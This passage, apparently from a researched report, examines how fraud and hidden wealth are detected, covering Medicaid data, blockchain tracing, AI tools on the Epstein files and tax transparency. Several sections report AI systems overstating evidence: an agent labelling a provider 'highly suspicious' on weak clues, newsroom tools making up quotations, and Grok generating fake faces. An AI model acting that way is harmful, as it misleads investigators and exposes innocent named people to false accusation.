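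The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, because its collapse led to closer scrutiny of those companies' accounts. They also estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. With that base rate, the imaginary model's precision would be 61 per cent. Securities fraud is broader than accounting fraud, though, so the base rate for accounting fraud is probably lower.

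### Who exposed the real frauds

An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17 per cent, the media and industry regulators about 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

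Employees had information that outsiders lacked, but those who spoke up often lost their careers. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged more of them to report fraud. In health care, where American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, employees exposed about 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

The study shows that a reporter's best lead was often a person inside the company. It covers detected frauds from years before machine learning was common, so it can't show what a good model would have added.

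The Financial Times began to question the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2015. Its investigation advanced much further after a former lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office gave the newspaper internal documents, which it began reporting on in January 2019. Its reporters also visited companies that Wirecard had named as business partners, and found a family home at one address in the Philippines. Wirecard's auditor had approved its accounts for years. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

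A model using the published accounts would have counted the €1.9 billion as real money, making Wirecard look healthier. The SEC-trained model would not have covered Wirecard, because the company was not listed in the United States.

### Checking politicians' lunches

Public spending data has an advantage over company accounts because governments often publish individual payments. Members of the lower house of Brazil's Congress can claim back meals, fuel and other work expenses, and officials receive more than 20,000 claims a month. HackerNoon's *How an Artificial Intelligence Project Is Helping* says four administrators handled them, which would be at least 5,000 claims each a month.

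A group of volunteers and programmers called Operação Serenata de Amor built a program named Rosie to check politicians' reimbursement claims. *Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019) describes how the group read the reimbursement rules, thought of ways a politician might get around them, worked out what traces each trick would leave in the data, and wrote code to look for those traces. A companion website, Jarbas, let anyone look up the claims. The published data included images of the receipts, some of which listed alcohol, which the rules did not allow.

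Rosie had posted 967 suspicious claims on Twitter by October 2019, and was best at spotting overpriced meals. According to the group's own research, members of Congress cut their spending on meals by about 10 per cent after Rosie appeared. This is weak evidence that Rosie caused the drop, because spending could have fallen for other reasons. Members could also have claimed more under other headings.

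Rosie's task was easier than detecting fraud in company accounts. The rules were explicit, each claim belonged to a named politician, and anyone could look at the receipt. This made a false alarm easy to detect, although the politician might already have been embarrassed.

Rosie could not make anyone repay the money. Odilla and Veloso (2024), in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, studied Serenata and a similar Brazilian group. They found that activists named politicians in public only when the authorities had not responded as expected. The exposure attracted press coverage and new supporters, but the activists worried about risks to themselves and about funding. Magalhães (2025) reports in *Direito do futuro* that Rosie no longer posts. Brazil's federal comptroller now uses a separate program, Alice, to check public tenders for irregularities.

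### The Medicaid data

In February 2026 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, published a much larger dataset, which covers monthly Medicaid payments to each provider from 2018 to 2024. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hospitals, clinics and carers. Axios' *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who used to lead the team, said the public could use the data to look for fraud.

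Each row gives the provider that billed, the provider that did the work, the type of service, the month, the number of patients, the number of claims and the total paid. KFF's *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026) lists what is missing, including patients' diagnoses, the place of treatment and the rates each state pays. Without diagnoses, nobody can tell from the data whether a child had autism. Yet the cost-cutting team said the data would have made it easy to detect large-scale fraud in autism diagnoses in Minnesota, according to HFMA (2026), an association of health-care finance managers.

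The providers are also hard to compare. An individual carer and a state health department can each appear as one provider, and KFF found that 10 of the 20 largest providers were government agencies. In *Before You Cry ‘Fraud’*, Guyer, Herring and Nolan estimate that the data covers about a fifth of Medicaid spending. They say that amateur investigators soon began making "confident but often inaccurate accusations" of fraud, but they give no examples.

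In a widely shared post on X, Jennica Pounds, who posts as DataRepublican, wrote that nearly $4 billion had gone to a single Brooklyn postcode with just over 30,000 residents, and that the implied spending per person "defies belief". RealClearInvestigations' *Citizen Sleuths Spotlight Red Flags Galore in Government Spending* (2026) gives the likely explanation. New York uses companies that handle billing centrally and pass the money on to many carers, and the postcode contains such companies, whose patients live elsewhere. Pounds told the site that she did not think the New York data showed signs of fraud "in and of itself".

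The same site used another analyst's map to check providers around New Orleans. Its reporter visited about half a dozen and found only two open at the listed address. That is suspicious, but businesses move without updating government records. The site concluded that neither its own visits nor the amateurs' work clearly showed anything illegal.

DoltHub (2026), a software company, asked an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude to search the same data. The agent defined five warning signs, such as an average payment above $15,000 per claim or more than $10 million in payments for three or fewer types of service. It ranked providers by how many signs they showed, then searched the web for information on the top ten.

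The agent itself judged four of the ten to be false or likely false positives. These included a state health programme, a county psychiatric hospital and a haemophilia centre that prescribed a drug costing $450,000 to $600,000 per patient a year. The warning signs mostly flagged expensive care because the agent chose them without knowing what each kind of care should cost. The web search corrected some of these mistakes, which a simple ranking could not have done.

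The agent was less careful with the others. It called one care provider "highly suspicious" even though it had found no lawsuit or investigation that named the company. It based this partly on the fact that other providers of the same kind in that state were under investigation. It also noted that the provider averaged about $11,600 per claim, while the state's past price lists showed a daily rate of at most $288 for the service. If each claim covered a month, however, the rate would be about $390 a day, which is high but far less extreme. The agent mentioned this possibility and still recommended a serious investigation.

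For another company, the agent noted that a firm in the news had an office in the same building, but added that the building appeared to be an ordinary commercial one. A shared address is as weak a clue here as it is with offshore agents. DoltHub published the names of all ten providers, including the four that the agent had largely cleared.

Better data does not prevent such mistakes. PBS's *Trump administration admits a glaring error* describes one by Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicaid. When he announced a fraud investigation, he said about 5 million New Yorkers had used Medicaid's personal care services in a year. The true number was about 450,000.

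The data may also miss the most common kinds of fraud. Victor Hunt, whose company sells software to home-care providers, told the health news site STAT that he found stable billing at 93 per cent of providers. Lambert, in *Trump Administration Says Home Care Fraud Is ‘Rampant’*, quotes him as saying that the fraud he saw came mostly from individuals cheating their own agencies. Hunt has a commercial interest in defending the industry, but if he is right, much of the fraud would be hard to detect, because a carer who bills for visits she never made would hardly change her agency's monthly total.

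According to The Economic Standard, the government had taken the data offline by 27 February, about two weeks after releasing it, and said it was making improvements.

Spending data is more reliable for comparing large groups. Villamil and colleagues describe research on public contracts that attracted only one bidder. Any one of these contracts may have an innocent explanation, but countries with a larger share of them also tend to score worse on surveys of corruption. Swedish cities with long-serving mayors awarded more single-bid contracts. Reporters can use such results to decide which town hall to look at first.

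### Grouping addresses on a public ledger

Unlike a company register, a blockchain, the public ledger of a cryptocurrency, records every payment but no names. Each payment goes from one address to another. An address is a string of characters that works like an account number, and anyone can create as many as they like without showing identification.

Investigators therefore begin by working out which addresses belong to the same owner. If Marta has 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.5 at another, and wants to pay a seller 0.7, her software combines both amounts in a single payment. It sends 0.7 to the seller and, ignoring the fee, 0.1 in change to a new address. Spending from an address requires its secret key, so an outsider can infer that one person controls both original addresses. The change address is probably hers too, although the outsider has to guess which of the two receiving addresses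 is the seller's.

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2013) applied these two rules to the whole Bitcoin ledger. To find out who owned each resulting group of addresses, the researchers opened accounts with exchanges, shops and gambling sites and made 344 payments. When a shop's address belonged to a large group, they could label the whole group with the shop's name.

One wrong link can merge two large groups, as it can when matching company records. Some software deliberately causes this error by letting strangers combine their payments into one, so that the ledger appears to show a single owner.

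### What the Coin Laundry could trace

For the Coin Laundry, published in November 2025, ICIJ and 37 partners collected hundreds of addresses linked to crime. ICIJ's *What is The Coin Laundry investigation?* lists scam victims, police reports, sanctions lists and court records among the sources. Reporters also found addresses by making test payments. GIJN adds that some people publish their own addresses, for example to raise money for Russia's war in Ukraine.

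The largest analysis was of Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company that the US Treasury's FinCEN called a "primary money laundering concern" in May 2025. Huione had printed some of its cryptocurrency addresses in its Chinese-language financial reports, so reporters did not need a leak to find them. They picked three that sent tether, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar, over the TRON blockchain.

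On TRON, each address has a balance, like a bank account, and an ordinary payment comes from one address, so the rule about combined payments doesn't help there. ICIJ relied instead on how exchanges, companies where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency, organise their accounts. An exchange typically gives each customer a deposit address, then moves the money into a few large pooled wallets of its own.

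The team first listed the addresses that received tether from Huione and that Arkham, a free data service, had labelled as deposit addresses at the large exchanges Binance and OKX. It then checked that these addresses sent at least 99 per cent of their outgoing money to the exchange's pooled wallets. Finally, it compared those wallets with lists the exchanges publish to show they can cover their customers' balances. This left 2,697 deposit addresses at Binance and 32,384 at OKX.

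Binance customers received at least $408 million from the three Huione addresses between July 2024 and July 2025. OKX customers received at least $226 million in the five months to July 2025. Of these totals, $77 million went to Binance customers and $161 million to OKX customers after FinCEN's warning on 1 May. Both exchanges had earlier pleaded guilty in the United States to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering.

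These totals are among the firmest in any investigation of hidden money, because ICIJ used ordinary scripts and free data, and others can repeat the calculation. They are also minimums, since Huione may have used other addresses. They don't show how much of the money came from crime, because Huione also ran a payment service with ordinary customers.

### Where the trail ends

ICIJ could follow the money only as far as the pooled wallets, because Binance mixes its customers' money there and records who owns what in a private ledger. Many countries require exchanges to collect their customers' identities, so Binance should know who was behind most of the 2,697 addresses, but ICIJ could not force it to disclose them. Binance told ICIJ that it investigates users who deal with Huione, but declined to say whether it had frozen any funds. OKX said it had restricted some accounts even before the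 US warning.

If Marta used Binance, the exchange's files would link her to her deposit address, much as the agent's files link her to Larch. Outsiders would need a leak, a court case or a careless post with her address in it to make the same link.

Criminals can also make the trail harder to follow before the money reaches an exchange by using a mixing service, which takes in money from many people and pays it out to new addresses. If 100 people each put in one coin and later take one out, an outsider has a one-in-a-hundred chance of matching a given withdrawal to its owner. The outsider's odds improve if someone deposits an unusual amount or withdraws the money a few minutes later.

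An automated swap exchanges one currency for another without requiring identification. When funds move to another blockchain, which is called chain-hopping, investigators must match a payment that disappears from one ledger with one that appears on another. They can often do this by comparing times and amounts, but each step adds some doubt, and after several steps two plausible trails may lead to different people.

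Other owners move their wealth off the ledger by exchanging cryptocurrency for cash. Shops and couriers in many countries handle large sums this way, often with few questions asked. *Canadian intelligence flags crypto-to-cash services as ‘knowingly facilitating money laundering,’ document shows* (Woodman, 2026) reports on a Canadian government memo that says criminals heavily exploit a substantial portion of these services in Canada. A reporter can find a shop's cryptocurrency address by changing some money there, then trace the payments into it, but the ledger does not record who took the cash.

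## Can language models and agents do the investigator's work?

To find out who owns Larch, an investigator has to read documents, decide which records refer to the same person, search for more evidence and choose what to check next. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, can attempt all these jobs. An agent is a language model that can also use tools such as a search engine, look at the results and decide what to do next.

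Language models are good at finding relevant pages in a large collection and at comparing names. Researchers know much less about how often agents make mistakes in long searches of the open web. Outsiders have used language models and agents most visibly on the files about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in prison in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. Congress required the files' release by law, and the US Justice Department published the largest batch on 30 January 2026, with about three million pages of PDFs, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images.

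### Reading three million pages

Editors told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that the search box on the Justice Department's website was hard to use. The BBC built its own database, and the Guardian loaded the files into its in-house search system. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that The New York Times built.

Reporters typed a question in plain English. A language model translated it into database queries and ran them on the released files, the newspaper's own archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. It then wrote a report with links to the pages it had used. A reporter who typed only a person's name got what the files contained about that person and what nobody had yet reported.

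In the Panama Papers, reporters could find only what they thought to search for. With this system, reporters could ask the model to find unreported payments, or coded language in Epstein's emails, and it chose the search terms. More than 100 journalists asked 4,500 questions between February and mid-June.

The developers told reporters not to trust any statistics the Engine produced and to check every finding against the original document. Their published accuracy test covers a program that finds duplicate pages, not the Engine's answers, so outsiders cannot tell how often it missed or misread a relevant page.

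Yang and Zhang (2026), who work for an investment research firm, measured this kind of reading on company documents in *LLM Latent Edge Measurement*. They had Anthropic's Claude read the latest annual reports of 42 large companies and list each one's suppliers, customers and other business ties, with a quotation for each tie. They combined this list with information from the model's training to produce 149 links between the companies. A separate AI agent with web access then tried to disprove a sample of 30 links. It confirmed 23, judged four plausible and refuted three.

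Counting only the confirmed links, the precision was 77 per cent, but the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 59 to 88 per cent. All three errors were among the links that the program had rated weakest, so a cautious user could leave out the weakest links. But no person checked the sample, and the companies included Nvidia and Microsoft. A language model's training data contains a great deal about them but would contain nothing about Larch.

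Simpler tools sometimes work better than generative AI. In GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*, Sisi Wei of the Californian news site CalMatters describes an attempt to turn disclosure forms into a table with generative AI. The results were unreliable, so her newsroom went back to PDF Plumber, a free program that a journalist wrote to copy text and tables out of PDFs. A program like this suits forms with a regular layout, and although it may miss an entry, it will not make one up.

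Any program that reads converted text also inherits the conversion errors. A 2013 email to Epstein described a Brazilian as "19yo", but the Justice Department's version read "=9yo", and a post on X then claimed that the email was about a nine-year-old (Miller, 2026, *DOJ Epstein Library's Formatting Glitch*). Language tools also still work best in English, while many owners' papers are in other languages, according to *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a briefing from CNTI, a news research centre.

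### Deciding whether two records match

The Epstein release repeated many pages, some of which the government had published before. The Engine had to recognise the copies to show reporters what was new. A program called Diff gives each pair of pages a score for how similar their text is and another for how similar they look. It adds the two scores and 1, divides by three, and treats the pages as duplicates if the result is at least 0.92. Two pages with a text score of 0.95 and a visual score of 0.85 get 0.93, so they count as duplicates.

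One person labelled 400 pairs by hand to test this. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that precision was 28 per cent and recall 86 per cent at the 0.92 threshold. A threshold of 0.97 would have raised precision to 64 per cent but cut recall to 26 per cent.

Diff's low precision may have hidden useful pages. It flagged about 630,000 of the 2.7 million pages, which implies that roughly 450,000 of the flagged pages were not exact copies. The developers' example query excludes flagged pages from a search for new material. Some of the false matches were versions of the same page with different redactions, and a less redacted version might contain the name a reporter wanted. The developers chose this setting because reporters on a breaking story had little time to read repeated pages.

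Language models do much better at comparing names, as GPT-4o did on OpenSanctions' test pairs. Banks have to compare names and addresses with sanctions lists. In a 2025 staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve tested four families of language models on this task against standard measures of how alike two strings are. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the language models produced 92 per cent fewer false alarms than the best older method and detected 11 per cent more true matches.

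Suppose an older program flags 1,000 wrong names for every 10 right ones. With those improvements, it would flag about 80 wrong names and 11 right ones, so precision would rise from 1 per cent to about 12 per cent. The list to check would be much shorter, but most of the names on it would still be wrong.

The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower. If the older method takes a tenth of a millisecond per pair, it can compare 1,000 names with a list of 20,000 in about half an hour. A model 10,000 times slower, working on one pair at a time, would take 231 days. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using the older methods for easy cases and passing only the doubtful ones to a language model. This combination was nearly twice as fast as using the language model for everything, and just as accurate.

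### Searching the open web

An agent that searches the web is harder to test, because nobody has a complete list of what it should have found. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies related to open-source intelligence, which is research based on public information. More than 20 listed hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent plausible details, as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. The rate was 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

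Even a low error rate adds up over a long search. Suppose an agent needs ten links to get from Larch to Marta, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are real is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent.

Results also depend on the test. In one study in the review, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91 per cent on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. Another study gave models the work that security analysts do, such as sorting through reports and writing assessments, and none did the harder parts well enough for analysts to accept. Newer models would probably do better. But Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents only where nobody was trying to deceive them, and people who hide companies often try to deceive investigators.

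Some of the clearest measurements come from research on privacy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether an agent with web access could put real names to pseudonymous accounts. It correctly named 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with 90 per cent precision, for a few dollars per user. When the researchers matched accounts between two collections of posts, they found at best 68 per cent of the true matches at the same precision, while older methods found almost none.

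These users had linked their accounts to their real identities, so the researchers could hide those links from the agent and then check its answers against them. People who take more care to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify. One in ten of the names was wrong, which is too many for an outsider who wants to publish them.

The method is of limited use for finding owners because shell companies produce little original writing. Marta may post on a forum about her flat in London, but Larch's filings will be standard documents drafted by the agent. An anonymous letter or email is a better target. Reporters at the Times asked the Engine to identify the author of an unsigned document in the Epstein files, and it found similar writing elsewhere with the author's name visible. Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* describes a larger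 attempt, to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. The newspaper used AI to look for unusual grammar and technical terms in hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts, and the results pointed to one suspect. Reporters checked the analysis against the posts but, unlike the Hacker News researchers, had no known answer to compare it with.

### Choosing what to check next

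The Engine produced roughly 60 reports on particular people and questions, and at least 20 contributed to published articles. That is a high success rate for leads, but reporters had chosen the subjects, and a report might have contributed anything from the idea for a story to a single document. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most leads failed the newspaper's checks, and many of those that never became stories involved living people and unproven allegations.

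Kirsten Danis, an editor on the Times investigation, told the Reuters Institute that "the real challenge is finding the unknowns". Her team had started with about 30 names and questions drawn from years of earlier reporting. A BBC listener found another important lead by searching the files for initials, shortened names and places. It was an email that led to a BBC report that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, had apparently shared confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy.

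CalMatters uses machine learning to suggest leads about California's legislators. Its program combines their votes, speeches and campaign donations, and looks for patterns such as a vote against the interests of a top donor. Wei said the first leads were "boring", so journalists told the developers which ones were newsworthy, and the developers retrained the program. It later found that some legislators avoided voting "no" on controversial bills by not voting. Reporters investigated for months before publishing the story.

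Other researchers are building agents that choose the next step themselves. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that follows cryptocurrency payments. At each step, a language model recommends whether to keep tracing the money, and a separate program selects the next accounts to examine. Another agent, for supply chains, focuses on facts that are still uncertain and tries not to repeat earlier searches.

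The survey lists as unsolved how an agent can tell when it has enough evidence. An agent that found Marta's name beside Larch's on one page might stop searching, although she could be Larch's owner, a nominee or an employee.

### What the files showed about Epstein's money

Reporters learned a good deal about Epstein's finances from the release, but they seldom had to infer that he was behind a company. *The Butterfly Trust* (Lazarus, 2026) used the files to reconstruct his dealings with Deutsche Bank, which opened more than 40 accounts for him, his entities and his associates. Some of the accounts were for Southern Financial and Southern Trust, companies in the US Virgin Islands through which he held much of his wealth. A banker gave Epstein's occupation as president of Southern Financial in an email about a cash withdrawal, so anyone who found that email could connect him to the company.

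Congressional investigators can ask for records that outsiders never see. The US Senate Finance Committee alleged in a report that senior executives at JPMorgan Chase, another of Epstein's banks, had coached him on withdrawing cash through shell companies instead of his personal accounts. The committee said this helped him hide information from regulators and the bank's compliance staff.

Amateurs also used AI on the Epstein files. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a Reddit user's database of more than 8,100 files released by a House of Representatives committee. On 4 December 2026, volunteers launched search tools covering Epstein's emails, flights and money. Resistance Kitty, Nightfire and colleagues (2026) say in *The Epstein Files Are Open. Somebody Tell the Billionaires to Sit Down* that every result links to the original record,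 so readers can check it.

Some amateurs tried to match the files with other data. The website Epstein Exposed, in its *Offshore Architecture*, compared them with ICIJ's offshore database and found a British Virgin Islands company in both. The site warns that software extracted its findings and nobody has independently verified them. The company's name came from a Justice Department subpoena, so prosecutors already knew about it.

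*Epstein Financial Shell Network*, another amateur project, maps 14 shell companies from 1.48 million documents. Its creator later limited each company's total to verified bank records and listed $17.6 million under an unidentified counterparty, which is sensible when a name may belong to several people.

DugganUSA, a technology company, offers a similar service called *Epstein Files Search*, which advertises 3.3 million links across the files and ICIJ's data. The count is the company's own, and it does not show how many links are correct, since a program that linked every document containing a common surname could also produce millions.

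### Wrong faces and invented evidence

Some people asked AI to identify people whose faces the Justice Department had hidden in images from the files. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, examined 31 requests to Grok, the chatbot on X, to unblur those faces. Bellingcat's research director, Giancarlo Fiorella, told CTV News Channel that 27 of the requests had produced fake images, according to CP24 (2026). The software cannot recover what is under a black box, so it generates a face that fits the rest of the picture, and anyone who resembles that face could become a target.

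Other tools linked named people to possible crimes. The Daily Star's *AI wiki turns Epstein files into encyclopedia* describes Jikipedia, a site that used AI to write a profile of each person in Epstein's emails, with some profiles listing laws the person might have broken. Reporters were much more careful about what a name in the files meant. A data journalist at DW, the German broadcaster, pointed out that a name may appear because the person subscribed to a newsletter, was mentioned by someone else, or wrote to Epstein. A count of mentions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

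Correct identifications can also do harm. Six months after the January release, DW found dozens of files still containing names, faces or email addresses that could identify survivors, witnesses and informants. Better search tools also make those details easier to find.

Speakers at a conference described in Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* reported that newsrooms' AI tools had made up quotations in summaries. Requiring the model to link to a source helps, because a reporter can open the page, but the page may not support the claim. Suppose an agent writes that Marta owns Larch and links to page 12 of a leaked file, where she appears only as a witness to a signature. A reporter in a hurry might see both names on the page and accept the claim.

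Models also make mistakes about ownership. In one set of tests that Zhang and colleagues cite, models confused buying part of a company with taking it over. An investigator relying on a model that makes this error could mistake a minor investor for the owner.

### Which hidden links are easier to find now

AI should help most with links scattered across public records, because a program can compare more records than any reporter could. Language models are often a small part of this work. Fabrizio Palumbo of OsloMet University and his colleagues combined Norway's official fishing data into a database that shows which companies share ownership of vessels and quotas. They had spent more than two years looking for false catch reports without finding clear discrepancies, so they gave reporters the database instead. The ownership links come from the structured records, and according to GIJN, a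 language model writes a weekly newsletter from the data.

Links in private files become searchable only after someone releases the files. DW reports that the Justice Department identified more than six million pages that might be relevant to Epstein and released only about half. Even published documents often omit the name an investigator needs. In the annual reports that Yang and Zhang studied, 28 per cent of the records described the other party only in general terms, such as "uranium suppliers".

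Claude did guess the other party's identity in a further 148 of the 547 records. For example, it took "our largest customer" in a memory maker's report to mean Nvidia. None of these tools came closer to finding a name that someone had chosen to leave out. But the audit did not measure the accuracy of these guesses separately, and they rely on knowledge of a well-documented industry with few possible customers, whereas thousands of people could own Larch.

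A false record is easier to catch when another record contradicts it. Deutsche Bank had said its relationship with Epstein ended in December 2018, but the emails that Lazarus read showed that some of Epstein's accounts stayed open until 9 July 2019, three days after his arrest. The bank says it told him in December 2018 that it intended to close the accounts, and then worked to move his assets out. A language model could look for such conflicting dates across millions of pages, but Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had studied verification much less than collecting and analysing information. If Marta's nominee signs every form and no other document contradicts him, a model has no more evidence against him than a clerk does.

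A language model has nothing to read when nobody wrote a link down. Between 2013 and 2017, Epstein's personal lawyer made 97 cash withdrawals from Deutsche Bank, worth more than $800,000. The bank kept little documentation of how the cash was used, and its records show when the money left the branch but not who received it. The lawyer has said, through his attorney, that Epstein needed cash for a wide variety of purchases because he did not have ready access to credit cards.

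## How do those who hide respond when detection improves?

People who learn that investigators can now search millions of emails may do more business in cash, as Epstein did through his lawyer. A tool that finds many hidden owners today may therefore find fewer once they have had time to react. Economists have measured such reactions after several new disclosure rules, and found that some people stopped hiding while others only changed what they hid.

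### When hiding stops paying

Suppose that before she bought the flat, Marta kept €2 million in a Swiss bank without telling her tax office. The money earned €80,000 a year, so at a tax rate of 40 per cent she saved €32,000 a year. She paid an adviser €8,000 a year to keep the account secret. If the tax office found it, she would owe €200,000 in back taxes and fines. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery each year, that risk cost her an average of €4,000 a year. Hiding the money therefore cost her €12,000 a year and saved her €32,000.

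In this simple model, a person hides as long as the gain is larger than the cost of hiding plus the chance of discovery times the penalty. Marta gives up the account once the yearly chance of discovery passes 12 per cent, because at that point the expected penalty (12 per cent of €200,000) plus the adviser's €8,000 equals her €32,000 gain.

She could then declare the money, in which case the rule has deterred her. Or she could take it out of the bank and buy the flat through Larch. Suppose this saves her only €20,000 a year in tax and costs €10,000 a year to run, but the chance of discovery is still 2 per cent. Her expected gain is €6,000 a year, so she buys the flat. This is displacement, the movement of hidden assets to a channel that is still hard to see. If a new register pushed the chance of discovery for flats above 5 per cent, she would no longer gain from buying it.

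Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, write that a tax evader who faces a higher risk of detection can carry on, comply, or change method. Changing method can mean putting a shell company in front of the account, moving the money to a country outside the system, or buying something the rules do not cover. An evader who complies has to pay the old taxes, perhaps with a penalty, and may face criminal charges. People who have not yet hidden anything don't face these consequences, so new rules are likely to discourage new hiding more than they undo old hiding.

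Most detectors rely on a single signal, such as a bank account in a foreigner's name. They make it harder to hide through that channel but leave the others open, so anyone who still gains from hiding will try to change the signal. Tanker crews did this when they moved from switching off their AIS transponders to broadcasting false positions.

### From bank accounts to London flats

The best-studied change in the chance of discovery came from the automatic exchange of bank information between countries. The G20 group of large economies endorsed it in September 2013, and the details followed in 2014. Most countries, including Switzerland, began sending data in 2018. Until the exchanges began, a tax office generally had to suspect someone before it could ask a foreign country about their account.

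The Common Reporting Standard covers deposits, shares, bonds, funds and some insurance policies, but not property. Bomare and Le Guern Herry wanted to know whether people had moved their money into British property for this reason. Britain's land records did not name the owners behind offshore companies, so they could not look up who was buying.

Researchers used the Panama Papers and other leaks to work out which tax havens people from different countries preferred. Some havens served mainly clients from countries that had joined the exchange, and others did not. For 14 years, companies from the two groups of havens had bought British property at similar rates. After the exchange was announced, purchases by companies from the first group rose sharply, while purchases by companies from the second did not.

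The researchers also matched the buying companies to the leaks and found the owners behind almost 4 per cent of the purchases. Owners from countries that had joined the exchange increased their purchases more than other owners did. Many of them lived in Britain, so part of what looked like foreign investment was British residents buying British property through a haven. Britain was offering evaders lower penalties if they came forward, but disclosures did not jump when it joined the exchange.

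The 2025 version of the study, *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, reaches the same conclusion. Around $45 billion moved into British property between 2013 and 2016, according to Bomare's *Working Papers* page. That was about 9 per cent of the money that left tax havens in those years, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris.

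The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The land records give a price for only about 36 per cent of the purchases, so the researchers estimated the rest from each property's type and location and the purchase date. The 2022 version of the study put the total at £16 billion to £19 billion, well below $45 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

The 9 per cent covers one kind of asset in one country, so it is a minimum estimate of displacement. Some people seem to have bought a new nationality instead. A bank that sees a Caribbean passport may report the account to the Caribbean country rather than to the country where the customer really lives. Parrinello cites a finding that deposits in tax havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50 per cent after those countries began selling it.

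### How much hiding stopped

Even if 9 per cent of the money went into British property, a much larger share may have returned to its owners' home countries. The best evidence comes from Denmark. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched every report that foreign banks sent to the Danish tax office, about 650,000 a year, to the tax returns and international bank transfers of the whole population.

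They first estimated how much Danes would have hidden without the exchange. For 2019, foreign banks reported 53 billion kroner that Danes held abroad in their own names. The researchers added 11 billion that they thought banks had failed to report, and 13.2 billion that Danes had brought home because of the exchange. They then subtracted the 47 billion that Danes would have declared anyway, which left about 30 billion kroner.

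The 13.2 billion returned to Denmark is 44 per cent of that amount. Danes began to declare another 20 per cent, and the tax office could now see a further 12 per cent but had not yet taxed most of it. The researchers estimate that the exchange closed about 70 per cent of the offshore tax gap, with a range of 56 to 95 per cent.

Most of this response is deterrence. When owners moved money back to Denmark, their declared wealth rose by the same amount, and they kept paying more tax in later years. Most of the effect came from the richest 0.1 per cent of households.

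The method could miss some displacement, though. If a Dane sold her Swiss shares in 2014 and bought a London flat through a company, the money would not appear in any of the three amounts that make up the total. If many people did this, the exchange closed less than 70 per cent of the original gap. A separate estimate, based on figures for hidden Danish wealth in 2007, came to 27 billion kroner. This is close to 30 billion, which suggests that the missing amount is not huge, but the estimate rests on the assumption that hidden wealth would have kept pace with the economy.

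Boas and colleagues also tested whether banks were reporting accounts as they should. They found 20,383 people who had sent money to or from their own account at a foreign bank in both 2019 and 2020, so those accounts existed. The tax office had a matching report for only 48 per cent of them. Some of the others had been reported, but the office could match only 68 per cent of all reports to a person. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the banks sent no report for about 30 per cent of the 20,383 people ((68 − 48) / 68). The unreported accounts were smaller than average and held about 17 per cent of the money.

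The exchange also seems to have discouraged new hiding, as the simple model predicts. *Global financial transparency and offshore wealth accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian households as they became richer. Moving from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top 0.1 per cent made a household about 30 times as likely to send a large sum to a tax haven in a given year before 2013, but only about three times as likely after 2013.

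The few who still sent money to havens seemed to have less to hide. Before 2013, a household's tax payments fell by about 7 per cent after a large transfer to a haven. In later years they fell by less than 1 per cent, which could be chance. The study counts money sent to a haven whatever it buys there, so switching from shares to property or cryptocurrency would not hide the transfer. Newly rich Norwegians became more likely to set up holding companies, but those companies sent money to havens less often than before. Alstadsæter and colleagues think the increase has more to do with legal tax planning than with evasion.

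### Accounts behind companies

Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man give a less encouraging picture of wealth behind companies. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses them to study about 4,500 customers from 2007 to mid-2019, including which of them the bank had apparently reported. The bank did not have to report 81 per cent of the wealth belonging to people from participating countries. That duty fell on smaller firms, such as investment advisers, trust managers and companies that set up structures for clients. Some of these firms have only a few owners, and a client who controls one is in effect reporting on himself.

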